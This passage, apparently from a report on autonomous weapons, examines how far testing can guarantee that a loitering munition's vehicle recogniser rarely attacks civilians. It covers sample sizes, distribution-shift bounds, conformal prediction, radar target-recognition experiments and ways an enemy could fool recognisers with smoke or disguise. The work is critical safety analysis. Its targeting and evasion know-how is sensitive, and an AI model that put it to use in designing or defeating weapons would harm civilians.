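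Kalra and Paddock later calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to test their safety. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were no worse, 100 of them would have to drive day and night for about 12.5 years, covering 275 million miles without a death. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take the same 100 cars about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles.

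A 1% ceiling per vehicle is far from these levels, and a few hundred clean trials, in which the munition attacks no civilian vehicle, can support it. A guarantee about a whole mission or a whole war requires many more. Suppose a government wants a 99% chance that the munitions will attack no civilian vehicles. At 95% confidence, the number of consecutive clean trials must be about 298 times the number of civilian vehicles the munitions will pass. A guarantee for one flight over 200 vehicles requires about 59,600 clean trials, and a guarantee covering a thousand such flights requires nearly 60 million.

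Collecting and labelling test images is a bigger obstacle than processing them quickly. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can demonstrate very low failure rates if a system handles few inputs in service and they can run it much faster on the bench. A recogniser can work through recorded images quickly, but somebody must first obtain images of millions of different vehicles in the right proportions and label them correctly. Butler and Finelli also warned that checking whether an answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

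According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), an overview of research sponsored by the British defence ministry, concludes that numerical methods will not suit all software but are a valuable aid to risk management where they do.

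### Ways around the limits

Assessors can shorten a test by using other evidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) starts from an assessor's confidence that a program contains no serious faults, based on how its makers built and checked it. If that confidence is 90%, the program has at least a 90% chance of handling any number of future demands without a serious failure. The argument works for a small program with a complete specification, but nobody could sensibly be 90% sure that an image recogniser will never mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one.

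Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a few beliefs that evidence can support, such as a 70% chance that the error rate is below some figure. It then uses whichever complete set of beliefs consistent with those few gives the most pessimistic answer. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) applies the method to a target of at most one failure in 10,000 demands for the protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. The classical formula requires about 46,000 independent tests without a failure to support that target with 99% confidence.

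Researchers have begun to apply the approach to classifiers, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). For a learned weapon, the difficulty would be justifying the starting beliefs. Littlewood and Strigini showed that short tests can support strong claims only if the assessor already believed something almost as strong. A manufacturer's good record with earlier recognisers is some evidence, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

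The 2026 paper also describes "confidence bootstrapping", Bishop and colleagues' scheme for releasing autonomous vehicles in stages. A small fleet runs first, its safe operation raises confidence in the next period, and the fleet then grows. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a rough idea of the pace. An assessor with no prior opinion who wants a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage can make that stage only one nineteenth as long as the failure-free record so far. At that rate, the record takes about 14 stages to double.

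Self-driving cars show how much evidence from service can establish. The city totals published by Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, add up to about 271 million miles by June 2026, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. Their test also requires that there be no deaths and that the system stay the same throughout, so the distance alone does not complete it. More common failures are easy to measure over that distance. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a 95% reduction. This implies about three crashes, against an expected 58 for human drivers. An independent study reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, using only about 50 million miles of driving.

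Munitions would be much harder to assess in this way. A taxi survives most of its trips, and its crashes leave witnesses, recordings and insurance claims. A loitering munition destroys itself and its camera when it attacks, often where its owners cannot inspect the wreck. If investigators notice only half of the wrongful attacks, a record of 299 civilian vehicles with no known error supports an upper limit of 2% on the error rate, not 1%. Staged release also exposes civilians near the early strikes to the risk of errors while the evidence is gathered.

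Any such record applies only to one version of the software, since each change calls for new tests, as Wallach told diplomats in Geneva. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to be sure that a repair had worked except to run the repaired system for a long time. Weapons that carry memory from one task to the next make this problem worse, because they can change without an update. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) propose giving test evidence an expiry condition and naming someone who must act when it expires. They examine AI agents that plan and use tools, but their remedy would also suit simple recognisers.

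## Statistical theory: what remains of a guarantee when conditions change

Suppose the munition has passed a test on civilian vehicles drawn from one region's summer traffic, and the results support a 1% ceiling on wrongful attacks. An army then launches it in another season, over roads that the war has emptied or crowded. Whether the ceiling still holds depends on what has changed and on how much anyone knows about the change.

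### Changes in mix, appearance and meaning

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the true categories while the objects in each category look the same as before. For example, fewer military vehicles may be on the roads after an army retreats, or refugees may set out on tractors that rarely left the farm before.

An object's appearance can also change while its status stays the same, as when a tractor is in fog or under snow. Statisticians usually treat this as covariate shift, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines as a change in the inputs that does not change the relation between an input and its correct answer.

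Finally, the correct label for the same appearance can change. A pickup that carried vegetables during the tests may carry a machine gun under its tarpaulin in the war, and an aid agency may fill former army lorries with refugees. The camera records the same picture as before, so no recogniser that works from the picture alone can be right both times.

A few former army lorries in civilian use can raise the rate of wrongful attacks well above its bound. Suppose the munition attacks 95% of vehicles that look like army lorries and 1% of other civilian vehicles. If former army lorries come to make up 1% of civilian vehicles, the share of civilian vehicles it wrongly attacks rises from 1% to 1.94%.

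### Fewer targets, same weapon

Suppose the munition correctly attacks 95% of the military vehicles it sees and wrongly attacks 1% of the civilian ones. If 20 vehicles in every 1,000 are military, it attacks on average 19 military vehicles and 9.8 civilian ones, so about 34% of its attacks are wrong. If the enemy withdraws and only 2 in 1,000 are military, the same munition, with the same error rates, attacks on average 1.9 military vehicles and 9.98 civilian ones, so about 84% of its attacks are wrong.

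In general, if a share m of vehicles is military, the munition attacks a share d of those and a share f of the civilian ones, then:

share of attacks that are wrong = f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + dm]

With these error rates, at least 87 vehicles in every 1,000 must be military to keep wrongful attacks below 10% of all attacks. The share of wrongful attacks tends to rise as a campaign succeeds, because each correct strike reduces the proportion of vehicles that are military.

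This problem is manageable if the commander has a recent count of the traffic, since the formula takes seconds to apply. The 1% ceiling still holds if the proportions of cars, vans, buses and tractors within civilian traffic have not changed. Engineers can also set the software to attack only at a higher score, though it will then miss more targets.

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in software that sorts users' requests and acts only when its confidence exceeds a threshold. They usually aimed for 90% of its actions to be correct. When requests that fitted none of the software's categories rose to 30% of the traffic, only 75.3% of its actions were correct under the old threshold. Correcting for the exact new mix of requests raised this to 93.5%, but the software then acted on only 45.5% of requests. When the correction used an estimate of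 the mix instead, the software acted on more requests, but a smaller share of its actions were correct.

### Fog, and a bound that multiplies

Suppose the munition wrongly attacks 0.4% of civilian vehicles in clear air and 30.4% in fog. If 2% of the test vehicles were in fog, the average error rate in testing is 0.98 × 0.4% + 0.02 × 30.4% = 1%. If 20% of the vehicles it meets in use are in fog, the average rises to 6.4%.

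The test could have missed the weakness. About six of the 299 test vehicles would be in fog, and this recogniser would spare all six about 11% of the time.

There is a general limit on how far a change of proportions can raise the error rate. Divide everything the munition might meet into situations, such as "van in clear air" or "tractor in fog". Let p be the share of a situation in the tests, q its share in use, and e the error rate in that situation, which stays the same. If no situation is more than k times as common in use as in the tests, then q is at most kp everywhere, and adding up over all situations gives:

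error rate in use = Σ qe ≤ Σ kpe = k × error rate in tests

Fog is ten times as common in use as in the tests, so the bound is 10%. The true figure of 6.4% is lower because some errors occur in clear air, which is less common in use than in the tests.

This protection requires a longer test. To guarantee a failure rate of at most 1% in use when k is 10, testers must show a rate of at most 0.1% in the tests, which takes about 3,000 trials without a failure instead of 299. The bound can also be wasteful when conditions have hardly changed. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which one small group of inputs is about 21 times as common in use, while everything else is almost exactly as common as before. Scaling the bound by 21 has the same effect as making the whole test set 21 times smaller.

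A more serious difficulty is that k must cover every combination of features that affects the recogniser. If fog and tractors with trailers each become ten times as common, and the two occur independently, tractors with trailers in fog become 100 times as common. A tested error rate of 1% then gives a bound of 100%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed it.

If a situation never occurred in the tests, k is infinite. Testers who filmed no snow have no statistical basis for putting an upper limit below 100% on the error rate in snow. Methods that correct for covariate shift usually assume that this case does not arise. *KMM-CP* (2026), for example, assumes that nothing occurs in use that was impossible in the calibration data. An army planning to fight somewhere new would have to show that this assumption holds before relying on such a method.

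### Adding a penalty for distance

Another approach adds the total variation distance to the tested error rate instead of multiplying the rate. This distance is the most that any event's probability differs between testing and use. A wrongful attack is one such event, so its probability cannot rise by more than that amount. In the fog example the distance is 18 percentage points, so the bound is 1% + 18% = 19%.

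That is looser than the 10% from multiplying, but the additive bound can allow for a condition that was absent from the tests if it is rare. Suppose no vehicles in the tests were covered in snow, but 3% of those the munition encounters in use are, with everything else in its old proportions. The overall error rate is then at most 4%, even if the munition attacks every snow-covered civilian vehicle it sees. Relying on that figure still requires somebody to know that snow will cover no more than 3% of the vehicles.

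*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that penalties of this kind weaken the strictest claims most. A penalty of one percentage point raises a 10% ceiling to 11%, but it raises a 0.1% ceiling to 1.1%, eleven times as high.

The distance is also difficult to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues note in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010) that nobody can estimate it accurately from finite samples without assumptions about the distributions they come from. Engineers can compare something simpler than whole images, such as the misfit scores used in conformal prediction. In an example from *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026), the total variation penalty approaches 200 percentage points, while a distance between the score distributions still supports a 90% guarantee. But computing a misfit score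 requires the correct label, so people would first have to identify vehicles in the war zone.

Ben-David and colleagues derived a bound that relies mostly on unlabelled images:

error rate in use ≤ error rate in tests + D/2 + λ

The term D/2 is the largest change, between the tests and use, in how often any two recognisers from the family that the developers might have trained disagree. Engineers can estimate a version of it by training a classifier to tell test images from field images. If the classifier cannot tell them apart, the images are alike in the respects that matter to that family. An army could collect the field images with a reconnaissance drone before launching any munitions.

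The other term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates in the tests and in use that any single recogniser in the family could achieve. It cannot be estimated from unlabelled images alone. Suppose a tenth of all vehicles are pickups that were civilian in the tests but carry hidden guns in the war. The images are the same in both settings, so D is zero, but every recogniser must be wrong about those pickups in one setting or the other, so λ is at least 10%. Ben-David and colleagues expect correct labels to differ little between settings. That is reasonable for their example of a spam filter moved to a new user, but less so for fighters who gain by looking like civilians.

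Estimating D also requires a margin for chance. With a million images from each side, 95% confidence and a very simple family of recognisers (one that can label at most 1,000 images in every possible way), the formula's margin is about 68 percentage points. For modern image networks, which are far more flexible, the margin would exceed 100 points.

A related approach combines a distance between the images with a limit on how much the network's output can change when its input changes slightly. *CalPro* (2026), a paper on protein structure prediction, describes the usual guarantees of this kind as "vacuous for deep networks". *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives a counterexample showing why the distance between images is not enough by itself. The inputs barely change, but all the correct labels do, and the error rate rises from 0 to 100%.

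*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) presents learning algorithms that can reject a task. They receive labelled training data and unlabelled data from use, then either produce a network with a guaranteed limit on its error in use or reject the task because they have detected a shift. They need hardly any assumptions about the new inputs. This is closer to what a cautious army would want, but the guarantee again includes λ, so the hidden guns would not trigger a rejection. The algorithms are also guaranteed, with high probability, to accept only if the inputs have not changed at all, so they may reject a task over a harmless difference. The fastest versions apply to networks with a single hidden layer, which are much simpler than those that recognise vehicles.

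### Reweighting the test data

If the testers know how the proportions have changed, they can weight the calibration images to match. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) does this for conformal prediction, which returns a set of labels that should contain the true one at a stated rate. Each image's weight is its likelihood ratio, which is how common such images are in use divided by how common they were in the tests. The method then sets the threshold from the weighted ranking of misfits.

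They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, using it to predict a range for the noise level. The ordinary method was meant to cover the true value 90% of the time and did so on unshifted data, but coverage fell to 82.2% when they changed the mix of wing shapes and test settings. Weighting with the correct ratios raised coverage to 90.8%, and weighting with estimated ratios gave 91.0%.

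Weighting reduces the effective number of cases, because a few heavily weighted ones dominate the result. A common rule of thumb estimates this number as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 20 of 1,000 calibration images show fog, representing use with 20% fog requires a weight of 10 for each foggy image and about 0.82 for each clear one. The effective number of images is then about 377.

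The method requires that a given picture mean the same thing as in the tests, that every kind of picture in use could have occurred in the tests, and that someone know the ratios. An army could estimate the ratios by training a classifier to separate the test pictures from drone footage of the area, much as Tibshirani and colleagues did with old and new data. But their data had five features, whereas an image has thousands or millions of pixels. The footage would also have to come from the place and time of the attack, and it could not confirm what the vehicles were being used for.

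*Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) addresses a similar difficulty in software that predicts which single failures would overload a power grid. The grid's controller changes the conditions in which the software works, so the likelihood ratio is "exactly the unknown quantity". The paper proposes taking a fresh sample from actual operation and checking the answers properly. For a munition, people would have to identify a few hundred vehicles in the target area shortly before the attack. An army that can do this may have less need for a weapon that identifies vehicles itself.

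Unlike reweighting images, fresh labels help with a change of meaning. In the experiments by Priye and colleagues, fresh labels after a mild change restored the share of correct actions to 91.3%, but roughly halved the number of requests on which the software acted. After a change twice as severe, the recalibrated software did not act at all, which in a weapon would be safe but would make it useless to its buyer.

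Barber and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the ratios. Engineers instead choose a weight for each past example in advance, for instance giving less weight to older ones. The loss of coverage is then at most a weighted average of penalties based on total variation distance. On Australian electricity data from the 1990s, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of cases instead of the intended 90%, and weighting recent cases more heavily raised this to 89.0%.

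The method handles gradual change better than sudden change. Suppose each example counts 1% less than the next newer one, and the front then moves into different terrain. The possible loss of coverage is still about 37 percentage points after 100 labelled examples from the new area, and about 5 after 300. The electricity company learned the correct answer every half hour, but an army may never learn what many of its munitions hit. Barber and colleagues add that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee coverage for data that bear no resemblance to the old data.

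### When the enemy chooses the conditions

An enemy who learns that a munition performs badly in fog can make smoke, whereas natural fog occurs independently of the munition's weaknesses. If smoke affects the recogniser as fog does, the error rate is 15.4% when smoke covers half the vehicles and 30.4% when it covers all of them. Against such an enemy, the highest error rate in any conditions the enemy can create matters more than the average over the test conditions.

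The ICRC cites research in which small stickers made the kind of image recogniser used in self-driving cars mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. It expects adversaries to attempt such tricks constantly in war. The enemy's usual aim is to avoid being hit, so most deception should cause missed targets rather than false engagements. Such deception can still endanger civilians. If fighters disguise their lorries as farm vehicles, the attacker may retrain the recogniser to attack things that look like farm vehicles. An enemy might also want false engagements, because they use up the attacker's munitions and discredit the attacker.

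A worst-case guarantee covers every set of conditions within stated limits, so nobody has to predict which of them will occur. In *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025), the limits allow every input to change by a small amount and a fraction ρ of cases to change into anything. To keep the promised coverage, the software must accept larger misfits and so return more labels.

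The effect on the threshold is easy to calculate for ρ alone. If the software must include the true label 90% of the time, and the enemy can alter 5% of cases at will, the threshold has to cover 95% of the unaltered cases. If the required coverage is 99% and the enemy can alter 1% of cases, the threshold has to cover all the unaltered cases. In general, the software must then return every label every time, so a munition that attacks only when "military" is the sole label left would never attack.

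*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in experiments with corrupted images. As one of the limits widened, the typical set of labels grew steeply towards the full list.

The guarantee also depends on limits that the enemy has no reason to respect. A bound on small changes to an image does not cover a tarpaulin thrown over a bonnet, which changes a large part of the picture. An army should have its own staff play the enemy and look for ways to fool the munition. Any success shows that the worst-case error is at least that bad, but a more inventive enemy may still succeed where the staff fail.

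### Operating conditions as a contract

The maker could reply that none of this refutes the original claim, which covered summer days over the farmland of one region, with listed targets and no deception. It did not cover fog, snow or disguised lorries. On this view, the operating conditions are terms of the guarantee, and anyone who uses the munition outside them does so without one.

This argument is logically sound. Richard and colleagues similarly conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about how AI agents in military command behave, but that narrower claims within a "bounded mission envelope" may be supportable if test methods mature. The ICRC's recommended limits on task, area and time have the same purpose.

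A robotics experiment shows how a guarantee can fail at the edge of such an envelope. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) set a 5% limit on safety violations by robots. The limit held in four kinds of changed conditions but failed when one numerical parameter left the range used for calibration. The median violation rate was 5.4% with the parameter at 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper advises calibrating over a slightly wider range than the robot is expected to meet in use. This is good advice for a munition's flying height, but it cannot be applied to a pickup truck's cargo, which has no numerical range to widen.

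Conditions can also shift while still fitting the contract's description. "Summer days over farmland" covers both a quiet week in June and a harvest with tractors on every road, so the contract needs either a separate ceiling for each kind of vehicle or limits on the mix of traffic. Excluding deception is worse, because the enemy can then end the guarantee at any time by using it. If the enemy did so throughout a war, the guarantee would never apply, and the maker would not have broken it.

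Narrow conditions also benefit the maker, who can respond to any bad strike by arguing that it happened outside those conditions. A buyer could require the munition to transmit its images and position before it strikes, and someone other than the maker to decide afterwards whether the conditions held.

Before and during the flight, different people would have to check different conditions:

| Condition | Who could check it | What could go wrong after launch |
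|---|---|---|
| Area, height and time | The munition's navigation system and clock | Jamming gives it a false position |
| Light and weather | The crew, using forecasts and recent footage | Fog or smoke arrives |
| Mix of traffic | Reconnaissance staff, shortly before launch | A refugee convoy enters the area |
| What each type of vehicle is used for | Intelligence officers, in part | Fighters switch to civilian pickups |
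| No deception | Nobody with any certainty | The enemy changes tactics |

Engineers can enforce the first row with written rules, such as an order to abandon the attack outside a set area or after a set time. Testers can check these rules as specified behaviour. Software that flags images unlike those in the tests offers a partial check for weather and unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't help when familiar images take on a new meaning. Monitoring results is also slow. In the experiments by Priye and colleagues, it detected a small change of meaning within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

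The quality of these checks can matter more than the quality of the recogniser. Suppose crews mistakenly send 5% of flights into conditions outside the contract, and every flight passes a similar number of civilian vehicles. The ceiling is 1% inside the contract and 100% outside it, so the lowest overall ceiling anyone can guarantee is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or 5.95%. Halving the recogniser's ceiling inside the contract would reduce that only to about 5.5%, whereas halving the crews' mistakes would reduce it to about 3.5%.

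The army would therefore need evidence about its crews as well as its munitions. *Human-centred test and evaluation of military AI* (2024) observes that many military systems rely on a person to correct the machine's errors, but testers generally do not check whether this works. To show with 95% confidence that crews misjudge the conditions on no more than 1% of flights, the army would need 299 independent launch decisions without a mistake, made in conditions as confusing as those of the war.

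## Experiments and trials of target recognition under changed conditions

Theory can put an upper bound on how much an error rate might rise when conditions change, but the actual rise has to be measured. The best-known figures for military target-recognition systems come from an American general's remarks in 2021 and a news report of 2024. Researchers have since run better-documented experiments, mostly on public collections of radar images.

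### Two accounts from the US military

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior intelligence officer in the US Air Force, described a test of an experimental target recogniser. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first searched for a single surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then searched for several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

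The 90% was the algorithm's own confidence and the 25% was its accuracy, so the two figures do not measure a fall in accuracy. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the original conditions, only that the program did well in them. Under the changed conditions, the confidence scores no longer matched the algorithm's accuracy, which is dangerous in a weapon that attacks when a score passes a threshold. If 90% was the average score, at least half of the individual scores were 80% or higher. Since only a quarter of the identifications were right, at least another quarter must have been wrong despite scoring 80% or more.

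The test changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so readers cannot tell from the account which change reduced accuracy. Simpson also did not say how many images were used. If there were only 20, five correct answers would be compatible with a true accuracy between about 9% and 49%.

The 2024 figures concern Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding military objects in drone and satellite imagery. According to Bloomberg's report, as repeated in a news text on Nordot, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84% of the time, while Maven does so about 60% of the time and 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary of the same report, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that the system's success rate dropped in other environments.

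Snow halved Maven's success rate, but the summaries do not give the soldiers' rate in snow. People also find snow-covered tanks hard to see, so some of the drop may be due to images that were harder to read rather than unfamiliar. The figures cover only correct identifications, so they do not show how often Maven mistook a tractor for a tank.

An earlier figure comes closer to answering that second question. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that the system's early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. This error rate is a share of detections, so it also depends on how rare real targets are. The 60% figure appears to be a share of objects, so comparing the two does not show whether Maven improved.

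More recent official statements have dealt with speed. Whitworth (2025), who then directed the US agency responsible for Maven's image recognition, said in *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium* that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants was the most vital thing in targeting. He went on to measure the year's progress by "how quickly you're running inference" and reported an 80% improvement in the models' time lag. The agency had also accredited two AI models. In spring 2026, Air Force Times was still quoting the 2024 accuracy figures. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven had made targeting more accurate.

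### Radar images from new places

Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft or satellite collects as it moves, and it works at night and through cloud. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognisers on MSTAR, a public set of radar images of ten military vehicles. Neural networks now score about 99% on it.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained and tested a modern network on the same images with the vehicle blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of background. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing, so the ground in each image contains information about which vehicle was there. A score of 99% therefore does not establish that a network has learned to recognise vehicles.

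Shaya tested how well the network recognised vehicles in new surroundings, using a newer collection of images with 40 types of civilian vehicle. He trained the network on images from two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil) and tested it on 77,791 images from a factory, a town and woodland. Random guessing would be right 2.5% of the time.

| What the network could see | Accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
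|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

If the roughly 1,960 held-out images were independent, a maker could have used the first result to state with 95% confidence that the error rate was at most about 4%. In the new scenes, the error rate was 77%. The held-out images were not really independent, because pictures of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates, and Shaya also used them to decide which stage of training to keep. But even if they counted as only 40 independent images, the bound would have been no more than about 15%.

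Showing the network only the vehicle raised its accuracy in new scenes by eight percentage points, so the background had been causing some of its errors, but it was still wrong about 69% of the time. Initial training on radar images did not solve the problem either. A network first trained on about 180,000 of them was 16.8% accurate in the new scenes, and it relied on the background more heavily than the network first trained on photographs.

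### New viewing angles and missing vehicles

The depression angle is how steeply a radar points down at the ground. Shaya trained networks on 230 images of each vehicle type, taken at one, two or three of four depression angles, and tested them at the others. Accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Networks trained at a single angle scored 83% to 89% on held-out images from that angle. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help.

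Older results look much better. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a 2020 survey, reports that published methods trained on MSTAR vehicles at 17 degrees averaged 98.15% accuracy at 30 degrees and 76.32% at 45. But those tests used only three types of vehicle, which are much harder to confuse than 40. The drop in accuracy on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to the drop on another, even when the angle changes by a similar amount.

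A bound's operating conditions can easily include viewing angle, because the munition's navigation system can calculate it. Shaya suggests comparing the angle of each new image with the nearest angle on file for each candidate vehicle, and sending the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. A munition without a human analyst could hold fire instead.

The rule would not catch a vehicle that is missing from the files, and Shaya's last experiment shows why gaps are dangerous even when most of the files are complete. All 40 types had training images at 15 degrees, but only 30 also had them at 60 degrees, the angle used in the test. The networks recognised the ten incomplete types only 9.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% when no type had training images at 60 degrees. They misidentified 89.5% of the images of incomplete types as one of the other 30 types, compared with 75% expected from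 random guessing. Shaya attributes this to the networks learning to associate the appearance of 60-degree images with the types they had seen at that angle.

The networks recognised the 30 complete types 68.6% of the time. A tester who checked only those would have had little reason to suspect a problem with the incomplete types, which in a war might be the vehicles local farmers drive.

### Training on simulated images

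Pictures of an enemy's missiles from every angle are hard to get, so developers often simulate them. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) describes software that produces 21,600 simulated radar images in under ten minutes on one graphics card, and reports that recognisers trained on these images match the best results on MSTAR. It also notes that recognisers trained on simulations usually generalise poorly to real measurements.

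In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), from US Navy and Air Force laboratories, measured how much accuracy can vary between networks of the same design. They trained 50 networks on the same simulated images, with random noise added. The networks differed only in the randomness of training, such as their starting values. On 1,345 real images taken at similar angles, their accuracy ranged from about 70% to 87%. On 114 real images taken at a steeper angle, it ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%, with an average of 54%.

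The steeper set was small and covered only two of the ten vehicle types, but chance could hardly have produced such a wide range. A developer who retrains a recogniser with the same data and method may get one that scores about the same in familiar conditions but behaves very differently in unfamiliar ones. Test results from unfamiliar conditions therefore apply only to the network that was tested.

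Rainey and colleagues also used some of the real images to choose the amount of noise, by checking the networks' accuracy on them. That accuracy was only 11% to 26% without noise, and 73% to 92% with the best setting. An army with no real images of a new enemy vehicle could not tune its recogniser in this way.

### Flagging unfamiliar images

A munition could hold fire when an image looks unlike its training data. Rainey and colleagues tested this idea by measuring how far each new image lay from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. They set the threshold to flag about 1% of images like those in training, then examined four of the 50 networks closely.

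| Network | Correct, familiar angle | Correct, steeper angle | Flagged as unfamiliar, steeper angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 69.0% | 26.3% | 87.7% |
| B | 79.9% | 67.5% | 88.6% |
| C | 81.1% | 44.7% | 81.6% |
| D | 87.2% | 80.7% | 95.6% |

Network D raised the most alarms at the steeper angle and made the fewest mistakes. Across all 50 networks, the share of steeper-angle images that a network flagged barely correlated with its accuracy on them. The alarm also flagged between 48% and 92% of the simulated images without added noise, though the networks classified at least 91% of these correctly. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such alarms cannot replace measuring accuracy.

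The alarm was more useful for single images than that conclusion suggests. On real pictures from familiar angles, all four networks were more accurate when the image raised no alarm. Network D correctly identified 91.7% of the unflagged images and 77.8% of the flagged ones. Holding fire on flagged images would have cut its error rate from 12.8% to 8.3%, but it would have meant ignoring about a third of the pictures. At the steeper angle, Network D would have held fire on 109 of 114 images, most of which it had identified correctly. Network A would have acted on 14 images at that angle and misidentified nine of them. An alarm of this kind can reduce the number of attacks in unfamiliar conditions, but it does not set an upper limit on the error rate of the remaining attacks.

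### Whether conformal guarantees survive

In the wing-noise and electricity experiments, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell only five to eight percentage points below the nominal level. Other tests have produced much larger failures.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) compared methods that predict a range for an engineering quantity. One conformal method's coverage depended heavily on the underlying model's settings. When the researchers chose those settings in the usual way, by performance on the old data, coverage under changed conditions fell from 100% to 54% on one data set and rose from 25% to 72% on another, so no single promised rate could describe the results.

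The same benchmark included a method that reweights the old data to resemble the new. The method gave no answer in up to 76% of cases because too few old examples resembled the new ones. A munition that behaved this way would be cautious, but its buyer would pay for many flights that ended without an attack.

Coverage holds up better when only the mix of known groups changes. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested methods on random mixtures of 26 groups of images. The standard method fell short of its intended coverage in some mixtures, while three methods that adapt to the mix achieved it in all of them. A method designed for the worst group also achieved it, but its coverage was far higher than intended, which for a munition would mean ambiguous answers and missed targets. These results are relevant to a road where the proportions of vans and tractors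 have changed, but not to a vehicle outside the known groups.

When nobody can label the new images, developers can calibrate on the network's own predicted labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) tested a version of this method on three public image sets. The method reduced the loss of coverage, again by returning larger sets of labels. Its theoretical guarantee weakens as the original classifier gets worse and as the images change more, so it helps least when a recogniser already makes errors with high confidence.

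### Forecasting from old results

If accuracy in new conditions could be calculated from accuracy in old ones, armies could test a weapon at home and predict how well it would recognise targets elsewhere. Some results on well-known benchmarks are encouraging. In 2019, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, by repeating the original collection procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the networks that had done best on the old photographs generally did best on the new ones. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues found that accuracy in the old and new conditions was closely correlated across many models and several kinds of change, including satellite images from later years and wildlife cameras in new places. The correlation was weaker for some artificial corruptions and for microscope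 images from a different hospital.

In recent radar tests, the ranking of networks under familiar conditions was a less reliable guide to their ranking under new ones. In Shaya's ordinary test, the network first trained on radar images scored 91.3% and the one first trained on photographs scored 90.8%. In new scenes they scored 16.8% and 22.8%, although the data set's creators had found the opposite order with a different training recipe. Hiding the background slightly lowered accuracy in the old scenes but raised it in the new ones, so a buyer who relied on the old score would have chosen the recogniser that did worse in new scenes. Of the four networks that Rainey and colleagues examined, the best and worst kept their ranks at the steeper angle, but network C, which had scored slightly higher than B at familiar angles, fell well behind it.

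Another benchmark, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), examined statistics meant to predict how well a network will generalise. Evidence from unchanged conditions was not enough to decide which of these statistics to use when choosing a network for deliberately corrupted photographs.

An army might test a recogniser in one unfamiliar condition and infer how it will do in others. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) examined this kind of inference in language models and, after controlling for accuracy on familiar data, found no clear relation between doing well on one unfamiliar test set and doing well on another. Results from text may not hold for images of vehicles, but this one is a reason to test recognisers separately in snow and in dust.

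Even a close relation between recognisers' accuracy in old and new conditions would mainly help a buyer choose between them. Predicting an error rate also requires knowing how far accuracy falls across the whole group in the new conditions, which takes correctly labelled images from those conditions. An army that has such images can test its own recogniser on them directly.

### From wrong labels to wrongful attacks

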